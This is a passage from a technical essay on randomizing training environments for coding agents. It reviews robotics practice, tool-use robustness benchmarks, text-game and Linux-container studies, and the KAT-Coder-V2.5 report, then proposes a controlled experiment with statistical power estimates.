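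Researchers also add variation in response to particular faults. *HuMBLE* (2026) added rough ground to the simulator because the robot's ankles were too stiff on real hardware. It introduced the rough ground only halfway through training so that it wouldn't spoil the style of movement the policy had already learned.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends that, for precise tasks, engineers measure the robot's important properties as accurately as is practical, then randomize what remains uncertain. It also recommends testing the policy on both the robot's normal settings and values left out of training, since either test alone could fail to show that a policy is too cautious or too specialised.

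## Randomizing the environments in which coding agents train

Domain randomization should be easier for coding agents than for robots, because a script can change many of the settings that differ between two computers. Several teams already vary tools, harnesses or file systems during training. But none of the studies described here trains the same coding agent on both fixed and varied machines while keeping everything else equal. The closest evidence comes from experiments with tool calls, text games and tokens hidden in Linux containers.

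### What a developer could vary

The table lists the main conditions that prepared containers keep fixed. "Cheap" means that a script can make the change when the container starts, or the harness can make it in its own code.

| Condition | Possible variations | What a change needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | A home folder, `/srv/app`, a path with a space | Moving the project and repairing absolute paths | Cheap |
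| User account | Root, or an ordinary account with or without `sudo` | A start option and the right file ownership | Cheap |
| Shell | bash, zsh, PowerShell 7 for Linux | Extra programs in the shared base image | Cheap |
| Network | On, off, approved hosts only | A container setting or a proxy | Cheap |
| Tool schema | Other tool names and arguments | Harness code | Cheap |
| Output format | Other labels, long output cut at the start or the end | Harness code | Cheap |
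| Test runner | Plain pytest, tox, a script that sets variables first | A small change to the project and a new check of the grader | Moderate |
| Versions | A second Python that the project doesn't use, or another version for the project itself | The first needs one shared layer, the second a new image for each task | Moderate to high |
| Operating system | Other Linux distributions, Windows, macOS | New images, Windows licences and hosts, Apple hardware | High |

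Builders can create many environments by combining changes that don't require a new image. Five folders, two accounts, two shells, three network settings, four tool schemas and three output formats give $5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 3 = 720$ environments from one stored image, so builders keep the savings they get from sharing images.

These changes are also a sensible place to start because other conditions already vary somewhat between tasks. The KwaiKAT team built more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages, so its training repositories must differ widely in package versions and test runners. Yet two of the failed commands printed in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* contain the familiar folder `/testbed` or the Python environment of the same name, so the layout of the machine can stay the same even across a large collection of repositories.

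Building new images takes much more work. KwaiKAT's build agent succeeded with 16.5% of repositories at first, and with 57.2% after the team gave it templates and a library of earlier successes. Windows images also require licences and separate hosts, and macOS has no public container images. PowerShell 7 on Linux would be an easy partial substitute for Windows, since it would give a model practice with the syntax, though not with Windows paths or file locks.

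### One task on a sampled machine

The invoice program from earlier can show how sampling works. Its bug is that dates ending in `Z` crash on Python 3.9. Suppose the training system draws these values for one task:

| Condition | Value drawn |
|---|---|
| Project folder | `/srv/billing/invoices` |
| Account | An ordinary user without `sudo` |
| Default Python | 3.12, without pytest |
| Project's Python, in `.venv` | 3.11, with pytest |
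| Network | Off |
| Editing tool | `modify_file` instead of `str_replace_editor` |

This draw is invalid. Python 3.11 accepts the final `Z`, so the bug doesn't exist on this machine and an agent could get full marks for doing nothing. A validity check has to catch such cases. Let $\mu$ be the sampled machine, $\mathcal{C}_0$ the original code and $\mathcal{C}^*$ the code after the human fix. $F$ and $P$ are the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, and $V_\mu(\mathcal{C}, u)$ is 1 if test $u$ passes on machine $\mu$ and 0 otherwise. The system keeps $\mu$ only if

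$$V_\mu(\mathcal{C}_0, u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u \in F \\ 1 & u \in P \end{cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_\mu(\mathcal{C}^*, u) = 1 \text{ for all } u \in F \cup P$$

The draw above fails the first condition. If the system draws Python 3.9 for the project instead, both conditions hold.

The tests alone don't show that an agent can do the work under the sampled restrictions. For example, if `.venv` lacked pytest and the network were off, the agent couldn't run the tests. A scripted solution can detect such problems by running from the agent's account with the agent's tools, finding `.venv`, applying the human-written fix and running the tests. If the script fails, the system samples the restrictions again.

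The grader should stay as constant as possible. It can apply the agent's patch to a clean copy in `/testbed`, using Python 3.9, so the sampled folder, account and tool names cannot affect the result. This also penalizes a patch that hard-codes `/srv/billing`. A machine's settings can easily spoil a grade. Environment variables that the KwaiKAT team's software set at start-up overrode other settings and gave the wrong reward for 6–7% of samples until the team fixed the fault.

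On the valid machine, an agent that tries parsing the date in the default Python 3.12 sees it succeed. It may then repair the wrong thing, as in the earlier example, and submit a patch that fails the grader's tests on 3.9. An agent that looks inside `.venv` first can reproduce the crash. The chance $q$ of a false assumption in the checking inequality is now above zero, and the two agents receive different rewards.

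With GRPO, all attempts in a group should use the same randomly drawn environment settings. Otherwise, an attempt could earn a higher reward just because its machine was easier, and training would reinforce its actions. The settings should also stay fixed within an episode, so that what the agent learns by checking the machine still holds at the next step.

### Random faults in tool calls

*AgentRobustBench* is the closest of these studies to a controlled test of domain randomization for language-model agents, although it concerns tool use in general and involves no repositories or shells. Zhou and colleagues (a different team from the one behind SetupX) took 199 tasks in which a model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, for example to add lunch with friends to a calendar. They then changed the tasks in 22 ways, in four groups:

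- Observation changes add typing errors to the request, or reword it or the tool descriptions.
- Action changes add a second tool with the same name or a similar purpose.
- Reward changes alter what the model reads about a tool's price or speed. The user might ask for the cheapest option when a tool with "Budget" in its name actually costs more. (The reward in training is a separate matter and stays the same.)
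- Transition changes replace the result of the first tool call with an error, such as a timeout or a rejected login.

Across 21 models, observation changes lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, transition changes by about 30 and reward changes by about 40. Larger models did not reliably handle transition or reward changes better.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. They replaced half or all of the roughly 4,000 clean training examples with changed ones. They left out transition changes, since a fixed set of examples can't contain errors that arise while a tool runs. For comparison, they used a model that another team had trained with the same method on clean examples only.

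| Test condition | Before training | Clean examples | Half changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Observation | 59.4% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Action | 41.3% | 49.5% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Reward | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| Transition, absent from training | 37.1% | 32.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |

Randomization didn't hurt performance on clean tasks, and it helped most with reward changes. It barely helped with action changes, even though the training examples included them, so seeing a variation in training doesn't guarantee that a model learns to handle it. Action changes are also the closest of these changes to having two programs called `python` on one laptop.

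The model improved by 8.9 points on transition changes, even though it met no such errors in training. But the untrained model had handled these errors better than the model trained on clean examples, so more than half of the gain recovers ability that clean training had removed. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate clean examples did far more damage. That version scored 59.8% on clean tasks and only about 2% after an error.

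That drop suggests that training under fixed conditions can teach a model to assume that tools always work. It is stronger evidence for such learned assumptions than most of what exists on coding agents. However, the paper doesn't examine why the imitation model failed, and the model may have lost the ability to continue after any tool result, whether or not the tool worked.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence, and their failure counts support this. Among 1,194 tests with an error, the model gave up without another call in about 240, down from 380. Correct calls rose by 106 and wrong ones by about 34. However, the benchmark gives full credit for calling the right tool again, even after an error that means the login is invalid. On a real machine, repeating a command that the sandbox has blocked usually wastes steps, and in DeployBench it was more common in failed runs.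 The gain may therefore not help coding agents.

A further experiment found that training on some kinds of variation helps with another kind, but less than training on that kind directly. Training on observation and action changes raised accuracy on reward changes from 18.8% to 23.0%. Including reward changes in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. The published error margins account for the choice of test tasks but not for chance differences between training runs, so the 4-point gain is less certain than it appears.

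### Adding irrelevant detail

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu and colleagues asked which training environments best preserve a model's abilities in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments and tested it in the others. The four environments were WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments).

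Agents tended to do better in unfamiliar environments when their training environments had more text to read at each step and longer tasks. Sokoban and SciWorld were high or fairly high on both measures, and training in them best preserved other abilities. ALFWorld had the shortest descriptions, averaging 1,572 characters compared with 3,114 for Sokoban, and training in it gave the worst results in the comparison that included all four environments. Realism mattered little, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, led to better results than ALFWorld, a simulated household. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

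Liu and colleagues then tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training episodes. An ALFWorld room might be described as having a blue wall, or a monitor showing a random shopping page. Rewards and correct actions stayed the same. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

The table shows the effect on success in the environments left out of training. Its results come from the second of the two starting models, which had first imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban.

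| Trained in | Average elsewhere, original text | Average elsewhere, extra text | Change in the trained environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16.8% | 17.9% | −4.0 points |
| WebShop | 13.3% | 17.7% | −1.0 points |
| Sokoban | 22.3% | 23.6% | +1.7 points |

With the other starting model, the paper reports relative gains of 33% to 43%, but the gains calculated from its own success rates are about 20% to 30%. Across both models, the extra text raised success in 11 of 15 combinations and lowered it in three. This is good evidence that the text helps modestly and does little harm to performance on the task being learned.

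The extra text mostly limited the damage that narrow training did to other skills. It rarely taught the model anything that helped elsewhere, and in 14 of the 15 combinations, success was still lower than before reinforcement learning began.

An agent should ignore irrelevant text, just as it should ignore a blue wall, but it should change its commands when it sees a second Python installation. Engländer and colleagues found that agents already overlook useful information in their output, and practice at ignoring text might make this worse. A training set for coding agents would need both kinds of variation, such as version numbers that sometimes matter and unrelated log lines.

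### Varied servers in unix-ctf

*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the machine itself. Its program hides short tokens in a Linux container, and the agent has to find them with shell commands. A token might be in a file's extended attributes, which `ls -l` doesn't show, or in a file dated before 1970.

Each container holds eight tokens, in folders drawn from `/home/user`, `/var/tmp`, `/opt/app`, `/srv` and `/tmp`. The program can also make the container resemble one of seven kinds of server, such as a web server, a database server or a mail server, with matching users, configuration files, logs and command histories. The agent earns 15 points per token and loses 1 per turn, so spending a turn looking around is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finding one more token by at least about 7 percentage points.

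Every container starts from the same tested Ubuntu image, and a language model writes only two short scripts for each hiding method, one to plant the token and one to recover it. The program runs both scripts again in a new folder with a new token. It rejects the pair if a plain text search can find the token or the recovery script fails to. The rerun catches scripts that hard-code the original folder's path, which was the main mistake at that stage.

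Of 750 attempts, 656 (87.5%) produced usable scripts. When the team reproduced Endless Terminals, an earlier method in which the model writes the whole container, only about 17% of 120 attempts passed. The two methods produce different kinds of tasks, but most of the failures came from building containers and validating tests. This supports making small scripted changes to a working image rather than generating each machine from scratch.

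Bradway and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these tasks with GRPO, once directly and once after a short imitation stage.

| Test | Before training | GRPO only | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 tasks with hiding methods absent from training | 11.6% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| InterCode-CTF, 100 security puzzles by others | 23% | 32% | 23% |
| InterCode-Bash, 60 shell tasks by others, score of at least 0.5 | 80% | 87% | 70% |

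The skill clearly carried over to new hiding methods in the same kind of container, but only weakly to other benchmarks. The 9-point gain on InterCode-CTF could be due to chance, and the model that did best on the team's own test did not improve on InterCode-CTF.

Bradway and colleagues did not train a comparison model with one kind of server and one folder, so their results can't show what the varied machines contributed. The 155 hiding methods alone may explain the results. They also trained each version only once, and the test containers came from the same image and generator as the training ones.

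### Varied harnesses in KAT-Coder-V2.5

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes the widest range of variation among these sources, in a model meant for real programming work. It distinguishes three ways in which a model can overfit to its harness:

- Format: the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and more of its calls become unreadable when the format changes.
- Context structure: the model depends on how the harness arranges the history, and does worse when another harness shortens or reorders it.
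- Control flow: the model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans poorly without those prompts.

During reinforcement learning, the team therefore ran the model in mini-swe-agent, which keeps the full history, and in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands, which generally shorten or rearrange it. The training data also included runs with changed tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts. In some runs, the team removed dependencies, supplied the wrong versions, made commands fail temporarily or cut off their output.

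The report also identifies running tests without first checking the environment as a common failure. In one example, an agent called pytest in an environment without it. The report uses such failures to write criteria for a model that judges training runs, which encourages checks more directly than relying on pass-or-fail rewards to produce them.

The report doesn't measure the effect of these methods. It includes no comparison model trained on a single harness and none trained without the injected faults. Its main evaluation uses Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so the final scores don't show how the model copes with an unfamiliar one. DeepSeek's similar claim about varied training data also lacks a comparison. Such statements show what experienced teams consider worth doing, but they are weak evidence that it works.

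### Doubts about varying the machine

Nex-N1's low score in mini-swe-agent suggests that mixed formats may not be enough. Perhaps a mix of tool-call formats fixes only the first of KwaiKAT's three kinds of overfitting, in which case a developer would also need to vary how the harness manages history and ends a run. The flat result for action changes in AgentRobustBench is harder to explain, because that model trained on exactly the kind of change that the test used.

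Variation could also dilute training, since a model trained in 720 environments gets less practice in each. The small experiments show little evidence of this. In AgentRobustBench, the model trained entirely on changed examples did as well on clean tasks as the one trained without them. With extra text, the largest loss in a trained environment was 4 points. These changes were mild, however, and a switch from bash to PowerShell would be a much larger one. Liu and colleagues found that too much irrelevant text did hurt learning. A developer could follow automatic domain randomization and add a new shell or network rule only once the model handles the current ones well.

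Varying the machine only during reinforcement learning may be too late if all the demonstrations used for imitation come from `/testbed`. Song and colleagues found that imitation produced most of the improvement, and in AgentRobustBench it nearly eliminated recovery from errors. Liu and colleagues found that an imitation stage protected against forgetting in the environments it covered but made forgetting worse in the one it left out.

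The most serious doubt is whether variety in machines matters more than variety in tasks. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) generated 550 artificial tools and 12,000 tasks that chain them together. They report that results on other benchmarks improved as the number of tools and tasks grew. Some of that improvement could come from more practice rather than more variety, but it suggests that a developer might gain as much from new repositories as from new folders. A new repository can also bring its own software versions, build system and test runner.

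Some developers may prefer to specialize instead. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model improved the harness while a 9-billion-parameter model trained in it. The combination averaged 44.9% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for ordinary GRPO in a basic harness. Removing the new tools and automatic reminders afterwards lowered the score by up to 7.7 points.

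That drawback is acceptable if the model and its harness always ship together. But a developer can't choose the user's machine, so specialization works much better for tool names than for paths, shells and permissions.

In the same study, hints that nearly gave away the answer raised success during training, but the resulting model averaged 32.7% without them, worse than a model trained with no hints. The hints had let it skip work such as finding the relevant code. A container with everything installed may similarly let a model skip learning about the machine, although nobody has tested this.

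### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same kind of bug-fixing tasks and change only what varies. Four groups would separate the main explanations:

| Group | Tasks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2,000 | One container layout |
| Varied machines | The same 2,000 | A new draw for each group of attempts |
| Extra text | The same 2,000 | One layout, with irrelevant files and log lines |
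| More tasks | 4,000, with half as many attempts each | One layout |

A model of about 9 billion parameters would be large enough to show a measurable training effect. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, ordinary GRPO raised such a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.2% to 47.8%.

All groups should get the same total computing time. Equal numbers of attempts would favour the varied group if its attempts are longer, because it would generate more tokens. Time spent validating sampled machines should be reported separately. Each group also needs several training runs with different random seeds, and any imitation stage should use demonstrations from that group's own machines.

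The tests should cover the standard container, new values of conditions that varied in training (such as unseen folders and tool names), and kinds of change that training left out, such as a Windows machine or a real Mac. Agents should get the same bugs to fix on every system that the project supports, so that a lower score reflects the machine rather than a harder task.

Small benchmarks won't be enough. Suppose the fixed group solves $p_1 = 40\%$ of tasks on unfamiliar machines and the varied group $p_2 = 45\%$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

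$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

independent runs. Comparing the groups on the same tasks should reduce this number, but repeated attempts at one task are no substitute for more tasks.

Success rates alone can't show what the model learned, so the experiment should also count environment checks. A program could record every command, such as `pwd` or `.venv/bin/python --version`, that reads a fact about the machine before the agent relies on it. Half of the test runs should state those facts in the prompt. Some checking on the standard container is reasonable, because an agent can't know that a machine is unfamiliar until it looks. But an agent that weighs whether each check is worthwhile should check less when the prompt already states the facts.

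| Result for the varied group | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More success on unfamiliar machines, with extra checks mainly when the prompt lacks the facts | It learned to identify the machine |
| More success, with no extra checks | It learned commands that work on most machines, such as `python -m pytest` with the project's own Python |
| More checks everywhere, with no more success | It learned to run checks without using the results |
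| More success, but no more than the group with extra tasks | Variety in machines has no special advantage |

In the last case, a developer with a limited budget could spend it on more repositories and leave the folder at `/testbed`.
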